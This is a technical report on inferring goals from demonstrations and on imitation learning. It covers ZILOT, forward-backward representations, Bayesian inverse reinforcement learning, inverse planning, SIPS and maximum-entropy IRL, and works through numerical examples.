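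ZILOT measures distance by the number of steps the agent would need to get from a state to a goal, instead of in metres. It learns these distances from earlier recordings. At each moment, it uses a learned model of the world to try out sequences of actions, adds the predicted states to those already visited, and computes the transport cost to the demonstrated goals. It carries out the first action of the sequence with the lowest transport cost, then plans again.

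The tests covered 30 tasks in five simulated environments. In three of the environments, a robot arm had to move a cube along a path shaped like an S, an L or a U. The table gives the average share of goals that each method reached in the right order.

| Task | ZILOT | Goal by goal, learned policy | Goal by goal, with planning | Averaged visits as reward (FB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting the cube | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
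| Pushing the cube | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Sliding the cube | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

Matching helped most in sliding. To penalize careless pushes, the researchers had enlarged the table beyond the arm's reach and reduced its friction, so a badly pushed cube was lost. In pushing, where the arm could usually recover, the learned policy that went from goal to goal did about as well as ZILOT. The short-sightedness of following goals one at a time therefore does hurt performance, but how much depends on how easily the arm can recover from mistakes in that environment.

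Another of their tests concerns how hard a state is to reach. When they replaced the learned number of steps with the plain distance between goals, performance fell, most clearly for a simulated running robot that moves much more easily in one direction than the other.

The transport cost ignores the order of the goals, except where the planner cuts off the list, so a cube that traced the S backwards would match the visits equally well. ZILOT is also designed for tasks in which the path matters, whereas a demonstrator who took the left-hand road only because of roadworks presumably doesn't want anyone to reproduce the detour.

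### How FB turns a reward into behaviour

The last column of the table comes from the forward-backward representation (FB), which treats visits as reward. With FB, a machine trains once in an environment, without rewards or demonstrations, and can then reuse that training for many tasks, producing a policy for each new reward almost immediately.

It does this by predicting future visits. The *successor measure* is the total discounted time that an agent will spend in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$:

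$$M^\pi(s,a,s') = \sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \Pr(s_{t+1} = s' \mid s, a, \pi)$$

Given this quantity, the value of an action under any reward on states is a sum, $Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M^\pi(s,a,s')\,r(s')$. But nobody could store $M^\pi$ for every policy, so FB approximates it by a product of two learned lists of numbers:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s,a,s') \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

The backward map $B(s')$ describes $s'$ as a destination. The forward map $F(s,a,z)$ describes where an agent is likely to go after taking action $a$ in state $s$ while pursuing task $z$. The distribution $\rho$ is the share of the training data that falls in each state. The formula includes $\rho$ because $F$ and $B$ learn how often the agent will visit a state relative to how often that state appears in the training data.

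The *task vector* $z$ is a list of the same length as $B$, and it encodes the reward. Substituting the approximation into the sum for $Q$ gives

$$Q(s,a) = F(s,a,z)^\top z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[r(s)\,B(s)\big]$$

To act on a reward, the machine averages $B$ over the training states, weighting each state by its reward, to get the task vector $z_r$. In each state it then takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$. If $F$ and $B$ are exact, this policy is optimal for the reward. For a single goal $g$, the task vector is $B(g)$.

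A demonstration comes without a reward, so Pirotta and colleagues need another way to get $z$. Their quickest method is to average $B$ over the states in the expert's trajectory:

$$z = \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[\frac{1}{\ell(\tau)}\sum_{t\ge 0} B(s_{t+1})\Big]$$

where $\ell(\tau)$ is the length of the trajectory. This takes less than five seconds and doesn't need the expert's actions.

### Is averaging the visits inconsistent?

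Wantlin and colleagues argue that this method can't be trusted to identify what the expert wants, even if FB has learned a perfect policy for every reward. Their proof is the two-state example. They let $B(s)$ be a list with a 1 in the position for $s$ and 0 elsewhere, so averaging it gives the expert's shares. They conclude that with these shares as rewards, FB would stay in $s_1$ and so "provably" fail to imitate the expert.

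The proof leaves out $\rho$. With the same $B$, the formula for $z_r$ puts $\rho(s)\,r(s)$ in the position for state $s$. If that position contains the expert's share $d_E(s)$, the encoded reward is

$$r(s) = \frac{d_E(s)}{\rho(s)}$$

This holds for any $B$, since Pirotta and colleagues derive the averaging method by taking this ratio as the reward. FB therefore rewards states that are more frequent in the expert's behaviour than in the training data, which need not be the states the expert visited most.

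Whether FB still fails on the two-state example depends on the training data. Neither paper includes this calculation, so the figures below were calculated for this report by dividing the expert's shares at $\gamma = 0.5$ by four possible choices of $\rho$.

| Training data | $\rho(s_1)$, $\rho(s_2)$ | Reward of $s_1$, $s_2$ | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states equally often | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.33, 0.67 | Stays in $s_1$ (wrong) |
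| Random actions, discounted at 0.5 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.83, 1.67 | Tries for $s_2$ (right) |
| Random actions, 100-step episodes, no discounting | 0.04, 0.96 | 16.7, 0.35 | Stays in $s_1$ (wrong) |
| The expert's own behaviour | 0.67, 0.33 | 1.00, 1.00 | No preference |

FB gets the right answer whenever $s_1$ makes up a larger share of the training data than of the expert's time. Random behaviour counted in the same way as the expert's meets this condition, because a random agent tries for $s_2$ only half the time and so stays stuck in $s_1$ for longer. Dividing by $\rho$ then roughly adjusts for difficulty. But if the training episodes continue long after the agent reaches $s_2$, or the designers balance the data across states, the adjustment disappears or works in the wrong direction.

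Wantlin and colleagues use discounted occupancy, whereas Pirotta and colleagues weight every step equally and begin with the state after the first action. With an even chance of success on each try and balanced training data, Pirotta and colleagues' method gives a tie after one step and the right answer for anything longer. The example in its original form therefore mostly does not affect the published version.

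In a harder version, where each try succeeds one time in ten and the recording lasts ten steps, the expert spends 59 per cent of the counted time in $s_1$, and FB trained on balanced data again learns to stay there. Training it on random behaviour over episodes of the same length gives the right result, with rewards of 0.77 and 1.74. So Wantlin and colleagues are correct that FB infers the wrong aim in at least one world, but we can't tell whether it does so in a given world without knowing $\rho$.

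Dividing by $\rho$ can also overcorrect. Suppose an expert spends 1 per cent of a journey in a narrow tunnel and 50 per cent at the destination. If the tunnel makes up 0.01 per cent of the training data and the destination 10 per cent, their rewards are 100 and 5. The tunnel gets the higher reward because it is rare in the data, not because the expert wanted to be there, and a learner that can stop in the tunnel will do so.

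The same ratio shows what separates this method from matching. One way to measure the mismatch between a learner's occupancy $d$ and the expert's is to weight the squared differences by $1/\rho$. Multiplying out the square gives

$$\sum_s \frac{(d(s)-d_E(s))^2}{\rho(s)} = \sum_s\frac{d(s)^2}{\rho(s)} - 2\sum_s d(s)\,\frac{d_E(s)}{\rho(s)} + \text{constant}$$

The sum in the middle is the learner's average reward when the reward is $d_E/\rho$. Treating visits as reward keeps this term and drops $\sum_s d(s)^2/\rho(s)$, which grows when the learner spends most of its time in a few states. Without that penalty, the best policy may be to stop at a single state on the expert's route. Rupf and colleagues suspect this is one reason FB did so poorly in their cube tasks. They also note that FB tends to do badly when training data is scarce, and their results can't separate the two causes.

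### Other ways to imitate with FB

Averaging $B$ is only one of the methods that Pirotta and colleagues tested. The same pretrained model can support several others, which differ in how they choose $z$:

- *Behavioural cloning* searches for the $z$ whose policy makes the expert's recorded actions most likely. It needs the actions, but it doesn't use visits as a reward.
- *Regularised reward* replaces $d_E/\rho$ with $d_E/(\rho + d_E)$, which can't exceed 1 and so limits the tunnel problem. It ranks states in the same order, however, so it fails in the two-state example whenever plain averaging does.
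- *Feature matching* searches for the $z$ whose policy has the same expected future features as the expert, starting from each state on the trajectory. The features are the entries of $B$.
- *Bellman matching* looks for a policy whose predicted future visits agree with each single step that the expert took, so it doesn't have to add up long stretches of the recording.
- *Goal following* sets $z = B(s_{t+k})$ at time $t$, so the learner always aims for the state that the expert reached a few steps later. In the tests, $k$ was 10.

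The researchers tested these methods on 21 tasks in four simulated environments: a maze, a two-legged walker, a running cheetah and a four-legged robot. They gave each method one demonstration and scored its return under the true task reward as a percentage of the expert's.

| Method of choosing $z$ | Average score |
|---|---|
| Goal following | 76.6% |
| Averaging $B$ | 68.8% |
| Regularised reward | 68.5% |
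| Behavioural cloning | 68.2% |
| Bellman matching | 59.1% |
| Feature matching | 50.9% |

Ordinary behavioural cloning, without the pretrained model, scored 30.9 per cent and took over three hours per task. Cloning works much better when the search is restricted to policies FB has already learned, presumably because each of those policies is good at something, so a single demonstration is enough to pick out a sensible one.

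Averaging beat both kinds of matching, which is more surprising given its flaw. The choice of tasks probably explains part of this. An expert that is standing, walking or running collects reward at nearly every step, so the states it visits most are the rewarded ones, and visit counts give the right answer. These tasks provide little evidence about goals that are hard to reach or last only a moment. Errors in approximating $F$ may also contribute, because both matching methods search for $z$ using $F$ as well as $B$, while averaging uses only $B$. Matching did worst in the maze, at 40 to 50 per cent, compared with 70 or more for the two methods based on reward.

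Goal following came first even though Rupf and colleagues criticise it. The results are compatible, because the demonstrations here contained full states, including speeds, and the learner had little freedom to reach each one in a way that made the next one hard to reach. When the learner started from different states than the expert had, goal following lost its lead. The method also can't go beyond the end of the recording, and it doesn't produce a policy that the learner could reuse elsewhere.

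In a further test, the demonstration was a series of yoga poses for the walker, each held for 100 steps. Averaging $B$ gives the same $z$ for any order of the poses, so the average can't represent the series. Goal following with FB scored 49.5, about the same as a policy trained specifically to reach goals (50.8).

### When the world changes after training

All of these methods assume that the learner acts in the same world FB was trained in. To examine what happens when this assumption fails, Agrawal and colleagues kept the pretrained model fixed and changed the physics, for example by doubling the walker's body mass, tilting gravity sideways for the four-legged robot or weakening the cheetah's motors.

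One of the results they use shows why visits are fragile. Suppose a change in the world alters the probabilities of the next state by at most $\varepsilon$ after any action, as measured by *total variation*, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. The occupancy of a fixed policy then changes by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this limit is 0.99, so the guarantee allows a change of one percentage point per step to move nearly all of the expert's time to other states. A record of visits describes the expert in one world, and the same expert might leave a very different record in a slightly different world.

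To fix this, they choose $z$ for the worst case. An imagined adversary shifts the weight among the recorded states, within a limit, towards the ones where the learner imitates the expert badly, and they minimise the difference between the learner's and the expert's actions under that weighting rather than the average difference. A light version of the method allows any shift up to the limit. A heavier version allows only shifts that some real change in the dynamics could produce, which makes it less cautious.

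Across 60 combinations of task, training data and type of physical change, both versions generally kept more of their return than standard FB imitation as the changes grew, and the heavier version usually did best. They took 5 and 10 minutes per task, compared with one minute for standard FB and more than five hours for earlier robust methods that train separately for each task. Caution slightly reduced performance when the physics stayed the same. The advantage also depended on good pretraining. In one walker task, the methods performed similarly after training on 100,000 transitions and differed clearly only at a million.

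These experiments don't settle the dispute over averaging, because the standard method in the comparison fits $z$ to the expert's actions and uses the average of $B$ only as a starting point for the search. The expert trajectories also came from a pretrained FB-type model, the same kind of model as the learner, which makes them easier to fit than a human's would be. The robust versions still imitate the expert's actions, so if a walker with doubled mass needs a different gait to reach the same place, the method doesn't search for one.

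## Inferring a goal from choices with Bayes' rule

An observer can set visit counts aside and look at the demonstrator's choices instead. For each choice, the observer works out how likely it would have been under every goal the demonstrator might have had, and Bayes' rule combines the results into a probability for each goal. The calculation starts from a *prior* $p(g)$, the probability that the observer gives to goal $g$ before watching, and a *likelihood* $p(\tau \mid g)$, the probability of the recorded trajectory if $g$ is the goal. The *posterior*, the probability of $g$ after watching, is proportional to their product:

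$$p(g \mid \tau) \propto p(g)\, p(\tau \mid g)$$

### Why the transition probabilities cancel

Written out in full, the likelihood is

$$p(\tau \mid g) = \rho_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi_g(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

where $\pi_g(a \mid s)$ is short for the goal-conditioned policy $\pi(a \mid s, g)$. Only the $\pi_g$ factors depend on the goal. Once a driver has turned right, the chance of meeting a red light is the same whether they want the station or the hospital. The remaining factors multiply every goal's score by the same number, so they disappear when the observer rescales the scores to sum to one:

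$$p(g \mid \tau) \propto p(g)\prod_t \pi_g(a_t \mid s_t)$$

*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) uses this formula for a world in which every action has one certain outcome, so the transition probabilities all equal 1. Because the transition probabilities cancel, the formula also holds when outcomes are random, provided that the observer sees the actions and the starting place doesn't depend on the goal. The observer still needs to know the dynamics, because $\pi_g$ depends on where each action is likely to lead.

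Suppose the hospital is three minutes along the left-hand road and the station three minutes beyond it. A driver who wants the hospital needs three minutes if they turn left and seven if they turn right. With $\beta = 1$, the softmax choice model gives the left turn a probability of 0.98 for this driver and 0.12 for a driver who wants the station. One left turn therefore multiplies the odds that the driver is going to the hospital by about 8. If the driver goes to the station on 19 mornings out of 20, the station remains the better guess, at 2.3 to 1. The observer can repeat the calculation at the next junction, using these odds as the prior.

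If a choice is equally likely under two goals, as the bridge crossing is in the island family, observing it doesn't change the odds between those goals, no matter how often the demonstrator makes it.

Some demonstrations are ambiguous for the same reason. In an example from Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, a green block and a red block lie close together on a table, with a blue block further away. A teacher who wants the blue block next to the green one could carry it to the pair, but someone who wanted it next to the red one might do the same. Carrying the green block to the blue one makes the goal clear. The researchers trained a simulated robot to give clearer demonstrations like this by rewarding it whenever it could infer its goal from its own trajectory. A second robot, which received the same sort of reward, learned faster from these demonstrations than with standard methods, especially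 when there were few demonstrations.

### Three tries and one success

In the two-state example, $a_1$ keeps the demonstrator in $s_1$, and $a_2$ moves it to $s_2$ half the time. Suppose the demonstrator takes the best action for its goal 90 per cent of the time, which is $a_2$ if the goal is $s_2$ and $a_1$ if the goal is $s_1$. The observer sees it choose $a_2$ three times, and only the third reaches $s_2$. The record contains three visits to $s_1$ and one to $s_2$.

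Each choice of $a_2$ has a probability of 0.9 under goal $s_2$ and 0.1 under goal $s_1$, a ratio of 9. With equal priors, the odds are

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^3 = 729$$

to 1 in favour of $s_2$. The two failures and the success don't affect the result, because each had a probability of one half under either goal.

If the observer sees only the states, a demonstrator who is still in $s_1$ may have tried and failed, or may have chosen to stay. The observer has to add up both possibilities:

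$$p(s' \mid s, g) = \sum_a \pi_g(a \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

The probability of remaining in $s_1$ is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.55$ under goal $s_2$ and $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.95$ under goal $s_1$.

| What the observer sees | Probability if the goal is $s_2$ | Probability if the goal is $s_1$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_2$, then still in $s_1$ | 0.45 | 0.05 | 9 |
| $a_2$, then in $s_2$ | 0.45 | 0.05 | 9 |
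| Still in $s_1$, action unseen | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Now in $s_2$, action unseen | 0.45 | 0.05 | 9 |

The odds from states alone are $0.58 \times 0.58 \times 9$, or about 3 to 1 in favour of $s_2$.

When the observer sees the actions, the waiting time is evidence that the goal is $s_2$, because each failed attempt shows that the demonstrator was trying to leave. Without the actions, waiting is slight evidence against $s_2$, because a demonstrator who wanted $s_1$ would be even more likely to still be in $s_1$. In both cases, the move to $s_2$ favours that goal by a likelihood ratio of 9, since only $a_2$ leads there.

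Longer waits widen the gap between the two calculations. If the demonstrator fails five times before succeeding, the odds are over 500,000 to 1 for $s_2$ when the calculation includes actions, but 1.7 to 1 for $s_1$, the wrong goal, when it uses states alone.

Waiting is weaker evidence against a goal that is hard to reach. If each try succeeds only one time in ten, the ratio for a wait with the action unseen is 0.92 instead of 0.58, because even a demonstrator who wants $s_2$ will usually still be in $s_1$. Nine waits followed by a success then give odds of about 4 to 1 for $s_2$, although the record contains ten visits to $s_1$ and one to $s_2$.

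Multiplying the ratios assumes that each mistake is independent of the last. If a demonstrator who chose $a_2$ by mistake tended to repeat it out of habit, three tries would provide little more evidence than one try, which gives odds of 9 to 1.

The fixed 90 per cent is also a simplification. In the softmax choice model, a mistake is less likely the more reward it loses. Suppose $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and each step in the goal gives a reward of 1. A demonstrator who wants $s_2$ loses only 0.8 by wasting a step on $a_1$, so it chooses $a_2$ 69 per cent of the time. One who wants $s_1$ loses 4.5 by choosing $a_2$, because it may never get back, so it chooses $a_2$ only 1 per cent of the time. Each choice of $a_2$ is therefore 63 times as likely under goal $s_2$, and three such choices give odds of about 250,000 to 1.

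### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

An observer comparing two candidate goals needs two policies, but a general reward function allows infinitely many candidates, so the observer can't work out a policy for each. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) deal with this by sampling in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward function $R$ is a list of $N$ numbers, one for each state, and the observer must find the posterior over all such lists.

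The prior describes the rewards the observer expects. If the observer has no idea, every value up to some maximum can be equally likely. If most states probably have negligible rewards, a distribution that peaks at zero is more suitable. For tasks with a goal, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior that makes very low and very high rewards more likely than those in between. Goal inference goes further by allowing only lists of rewards with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else.

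The likelihood is the softmax choice model again, with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. In Ramachandran and Amir's notation, $Q^*$ is the value of an action under $R$, and $Z_i$ is the formula's denominator at the $i$-th choice. The model assumes that the demonstrator pursues reward rather than exploring, and that its policy doesn't change over time.

To draw samples, the algorithm takes a random walk through the space of reward functions. It starts from a random list and proposes a small change to it. If the new list has a higher posterior probability, the walk moves there. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old one, so a list half as probable gets accepted half the time. In the long run, the walk visits each list in proportion to its posterior probability, and the average of the lists it visits estimates the posterior mean. (Visit counts are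 the right measure here, because the acceptance rule makes them so.)

Computing $Q^*$ takes the most work, because each proposed reward function requires solving a new planning problem and the walk may need a great many proposals. Ramachandran and Amir's version, PolicyWalk, reduces this work by keeping the best policy for the current rewards. As long as that policy stays the same, the values are a linear function of the rewards and are quick to update. After each proposal, the algorithm checks whether any action now has a higher value than the policy's action. It plans again only if one does, starting from the old policy, which usually needs just a few corrections.

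Ramachandran and Amir also prove that the walk needs a number of steps proportional to $N^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ to come within $\varepsilon$ of the posterior. For a thousand states, $N^2$ is a million. The proof assumes a uniform prior and rewards no larger than a constant divided by $N$. Rescaling the rewards to fit this limit changes the likelihood, although they consider it harmless because the best policy stays the same. With $\alpha$ fixed, smaller rewards mean smaller differences in $Q^*$, so in a large world the guarantee covers only demonstrators who choose almost at random. Raising $\alpha$ to compensate makes the bound grow exponentially.

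A more serious problem for inferring goals is that the paper's formula for the posterior merges all the $Z_i$ into one constant. That constant cancels when the walk compares two reward functions, but $Z_i$ depends on $R$ and differs between the two. Without it, a reward function scores well if the chosen actions have high values, even when the rejected actions have higher ones.

In the two-state example with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, choosing $a_2$ in $s_1$ is worth 0.67 to someone who wants $s_2$ and 1.5 to someone who wants $s_1$, because the latter is already at the goal and collecting reward. Without the $Z_i$, three tries give odds of 12 to 1 for $s_1$, but including the $Z_i$ gives odds of 3.7 to 1 for $s_2$. The posterior of Wantlin and colleagues has a similar term, $Z_g$, for the trajectory as a whole.

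Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on randomly generated worlds with 10 to 1,000 states, using two kinds of demonstrator. One had learned a slightly suboptimal policy by trial and error, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. With both, the method recovered the rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm and led to better policies. This is encouraging because neither kind of demonstrator followed the softmax model exactly, though both were simulated.

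A full posterior also helps an observer who has to act before being certain of the goal. The expected return of any fixed policy is linear in the rewards, so the policy with the highest expected return is the best one for the *average* reward function under the posterior. Suppose a self-driving car assigns a probability of 0.6 to the station being the goal and 0.4 to the hospital. The right-hand road is the quickest route to the station, but the left-hand road passes the hospital on the way there. If the car earns the reward for any place it passes, the left-hand road may be the better choice.

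### Do people reason this way?

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) begin with a woman who is walking down the street, then pauses, turns round and runs in the opposite direction. She may be behaving erratically, she may have changed her mind about where to go, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter. They turn these three explanations into models of how people infer goals. *Inverse planning* is their name for running a model of planning backwards, from actions to the goal behind them.

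All their models use Bayes' rule and a softmax choice model, but they allow different kinds of goals:

- In the *fixed-goal* model, the agent pursues one goal until it gets there, so any detour has to be noise.
- In the *changing-goal* model, the agent may switch to another goal after any step.
- In the *subgoal* model, the agent may visit another place on the way to its final goal.
- In the *last-step* rule, the goal is probably whatever the agent has just moved towards. This is the changing-goal model with a switching probability of 1, so earlier steps count for nothing.

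In their first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through a maze of 17 by 9 squares. The researchers told them that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked goals, A, B or C, and that it couldn't pass through walls. The animation paused partway along the path, and the participants chose the likeliest goal and rated how likely the others were relative to it. The 99 animations varied the path, the position of C, the length of the path shown and whether the wall had a gap.

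People judged the dot's goal partly by the routes it could have taken but didn't. A wall stood between the start and the goals A and B, which were in the top and bottom right-hand corners. When the wall was solid, the dot had to go round its upper end to reach either corner, and people gave A and B similar probabilities until it had passed the wall. When the wall had a gap, the same early steps made people think B much less likely, because a dot heading for B could have gone through the gap. A count of visited squares would not distinguish the two versions, because the movements were the same.

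The changing-goal model explained the judgements best, with $\beta = 2$ and a switching probability of 0.25 per step. To see how switching affects the calculation, suppose that the three goals are equally likely at the start and that an alien which switches picks again from all three. Suppose also that a step towards a goal is nine times as likely if the alien has that goal as if it has either of the others. After seven steps towards A, the changing-goal model gives A a probability of 98 per cent. One step towards B then brings A and B level, and a second raises B to 88 per cent. The fixed-goal model would need seven steps towards B to bring them level, because it gives old and new steps the same weight.

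A switching probability of 0.25 is hard to take literally. It would mean that an alien keeps a goal for only four steps on average, while paths in the experiment had up to 16. Participants may instead have given more weight to the most recent steps, which would have much the same effect on their ratings. The experiment also gave them a list of possible goals and a reason to assume that the dot had one. The experiment is good evidence that people weigh a path against the alternatives, but in daily life an observer also has to think of the possible goals.

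### Plans that fail

People often make plans that fail, but observers can still tell what they wanted. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, note that even 18-month-old infants offer to help adults whose plans have failed. They give the example of an agent in a maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three coloured gems. The agent uses its only key on a door on the way to the blue gem, then finds a second locked door behind it. It is now stuck because it didn't collect two keys first.

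An agent that planned perfectly for the blue gem would never have opened that door, so an observer who assumes perfect planning must rule out the blue gem. The softmax model can have a milder form of this problem, because it makes mistakes exponentially rarer the worse they are, and permanent failure is a very bad outcome. Suppose instead that 30 per cent of agents who want the blue gem stop planning before they notice the second door, while only 2 per cent of agents who want another gem would open the first one. Opening the first door then multiplies the odds of the blue gem by 15.

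Zhi-Xuan and colleagues build this idea into a model of the agent. The agent examines a limited number of possible future states, tending to look first at those that seem close to the goal. It then carries out a partial plan that leads to a promising state, and plans again from there. The limit is random and, with the settings they used to generate imperfect behaviour, averages about 38 states in a maze game with roughly 100,000. The agent follows each plan exactly, so its mistakes come from planning too little.

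The observer now has to infer the plan along with the goal. The Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. With every new observation, it raises the weight of hypotheses that predicted what the agent did and lowers the weight of the rest. It extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it or does something unexpected. Unlike Bayesian IRL, SIPS therefore doesn't have to compute a complete policy for each goal in advance.

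Backtracking shows the difference between the two models most clearly. In one trajectory, an agent picks up a key, sets off and then turns back for a second key, which it needs for the blue gem. SIPS at first rated the yellow gem as the most likely goal, then switched to the blue one when the agent turned back. Eight people who watched the same trajectory revised their judgements in almost the same way, and their average ratings correlated with the algorithm's at 0.99. Bayesian IRL still rated the yellow gem most likely after the agent turned back, and its correlation with people's ratings was 0.80. Across ten trajectories, six of them inefficient or failed, the correlations were 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for Bayesian IRL.

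Part of that difference may come from the researchers' settings for Bayesian IRL, which were $\gamma = 0.9$ and a noise setting of 1. If the agent receives a single reward of 1 for a gem 20 steps away, the gem's current value is only 0.12, and a step in the wrong direction lowers that value by about 0.02. A softmax agent would then be almost as likely to walk away from the gem as towards it, so turning back is very weak evidence about its goal. With a less noisy setting, the same steps would have been stronger evidence.

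Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the accuracy and speed of SIPS with those of two versions of Bayesian IRL on four tasks. The standard version planned by sampling states at random. The "oracle" version was given the states in the recorded trajectories in advance and concentrated its planning on them, which a real observer couldn't do. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the trajectory, and its average computing time per step.

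| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Standard Bayesian IRL | Oracle Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 86%, 0.1 s |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s | 80%, 7 s |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s | 96%, 2.1 s |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s | 100%, 6 s |

SIPS was between 15 and 180 times as fast as standard Bayesian IRL in the three larger tasks, and far more accurate. In two of them, standard Bayesian IRL did no better than guessing because it hadn't finished computing the policies. In the taxi task, which has only 125 states, standard Bayesian IRL could plan properly and was faster and more accurate than SIPS.

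The oracle version ranked the true goal first more often than SIPS in all four tasks by this stage. So the main advantage of SIPS here is that its planning takes less computation, and the figures don't show that its model of the agent is better at identifying the goal late in a trajectory. SIPS did better earlier on. After a quarter of the trajectory in the gem task, it was right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the oracle version. SIPS was also more confident in the true goal. Late in the gem task, it gave that goal an average probability of 0.61, compared with 0.42 for the oracle version, even though the oracle version usually ranked it first.

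The imperfect trajectories in these tests came from the agent model that SIPS assumes, with matching settings, which favours SIPS. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also recorded five people, with 30 trajectories each. SIPS ranked their true goal first 79 per cent of the time in the gem task and 73 per cent in the block task, compared with 73 and 87 per cent for agents that matched its assumptions. People who spell words with blocks presumably plan in ways that the model doesn't capture. The algorithm also chooses from a short list of final goals, so it can't allow for someone picking up a gem only to pay for something else.

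## The term that accounts for easy and hard goals

Some goals are so easy to satisfy that people often satisfy them by accident. Anyone who walks into a room ends up in one half of it or the other, whether or not they care which. An observer who scores each goal only by how well a trajectory satisfies it will therefore give easy goals too much credit. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a model that avoids this by comparing the trajectory with every other trajectory the demonstrator could have followed. For a goal $g$, it gives a trajectory the probability

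$$p(\tau\mid g)=\frac{1}{Z_g}\;\rho_0(s_0)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\;\exp\Big(\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The sum in the exponent is the trajectory's undiscounted return under goal $g$. The factors before it are the probabilities of the starting state and of each transition. The *normalising term* $Z_g$ is the sum of everything to its right over all possible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the trajectory probabilities sum to one.

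The exponential comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Abbeel and Ng look for behaviour whose feature totals match the expert's, but many mixtures of policies can do this. Ziebart and colleagues choose the most spread-out distribution over trajectories that matches the totals, so it adds no preference that the demonstrations don't support. When each action has only one possible outcome, trajectories with equal returns are equally likely, and one extra unit of return makes a trajectory $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely.

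Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each goal:

$$p(g\mid\tau)\propto p(g)\,\exp\Big(\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t)-\log Z_g\Big)$$

The starting and transition probabilities of the recorded trajectory cancel, as before, but they remain inside $Z_g$, which causes trouble when outcomes are random.

### Stopping on the doormat

Suppose a room has 100 cells, 50 of them in the left half, and one of those 50 is a doormat. Someone walks in and stops on the doormat. They may have wanted to be on the doormat, or only to be in the left half. For simplicity, suppose there is one path to each cell, and a path's return is 0 if it satisfies the goal and minus infinity if it doesn't. The exponential of the return is then 1 or 0, respectively.

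Stopping on the doormat satisfies both goals, so without $Z_g$ they would score equally. But 50 paths satisfy "be in the left half" and only one satisfies "be on the doormat", so $Z_g$ is 50 for the first goal and 1 for the second. The likelihoods are therefore 1/50 and 1, and with equal priors the doormat goal is 50 times as probable. A person who only wanted to be in the left half would have stopped on some other cell 49 times out of 50.

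A prior that strongly favours the left half can still outweigh this. The figure of 50 also assumes that the person never misses the goal. If satisfying the goal has a return of 1 and missing it has a return of 0, the odds in favour of the doormat are only 1.8 to 1, because someone who wanted it so mildly would usually stop somewhere else. The odds rise to 30 to 1 if satisfying the goal has a return of 5, and to almost 50 to 1 if it has a return of 10.

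Psychologists who study how people learn concepts call the same effect the *size principle*. Suppose a teacher gives 60 as an example of some class of numbers between 1 and 100. That range contains ten multiples of ten and fifty even numbers. If the teacher picked at random from the class, the probability of picking 60 was 1/10 if the class is multiples of ten and 1/50 if it is even numbers, which favours multiples of ten by 5 to 1. If the teacher then adds 30 and 50, the odds rise to 125 to 1. People's judgements follow the same pattern, in that they generalise less widely as they see more examples within the same range.

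The size principle applies only if the class influenced the choice of example. If a computer draws a number from the whole range and the teacher only confirms that it belongs, the size of the class makes no difference. Similarly, if the person stopped at the doormat because their phone rang, the stop no longer favours one goal over the other.

### The soft value of the starting state

$Z_g$ adds up all trajectories, and in most worlds there are far too many to list. With deterministic dynamics, an observer can compute it by working backwards. Let $Z_g(s)$ be the sum of the exponentiated returns of all paths from state $s$ to the end. Every such path begins with one action, which leads to a known next state $s'$, so

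$$Z_g(s)=\sum_a e^{\,r_g(s,a)}\,Z_g(s')$$

Writing $V_g(s)$ for $\log Z_g(s)$ gives

$$V_g(s)=\log\sum_a \exp\big(r_g(s,a)+V_g(s')\big)$$

This is the equation for the *soft value* of a state, its value to an agent that is rewarded both for return and for keeping its choices random. Such an agent chooses action $a$ with probability $\exp(r_g(s,a)+V_g(s')-V_g(s))$. When the observer multiplies these probabilities along a trajectory, each $V_g(s')$ cancels with the same term at the next step. This leaves only the return and the soft value of the starting state, so $\log Z_g = V_g(s_0)$.

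The driver who can reach the station in four minutes or six has two paths, with returns of $-4$ and $-6$. Here $Z_g = e^{-4}+e^{-6} = 0.0208$, and its logarithm, the soft value, is $-3.87$. The driver's average return is $-4.24$, since they sometimes take the slower road, and the bonus for randomness adds 0.37. The soft value is slightly higher than the best road's return of $-4$ because the driver also has the second road available.

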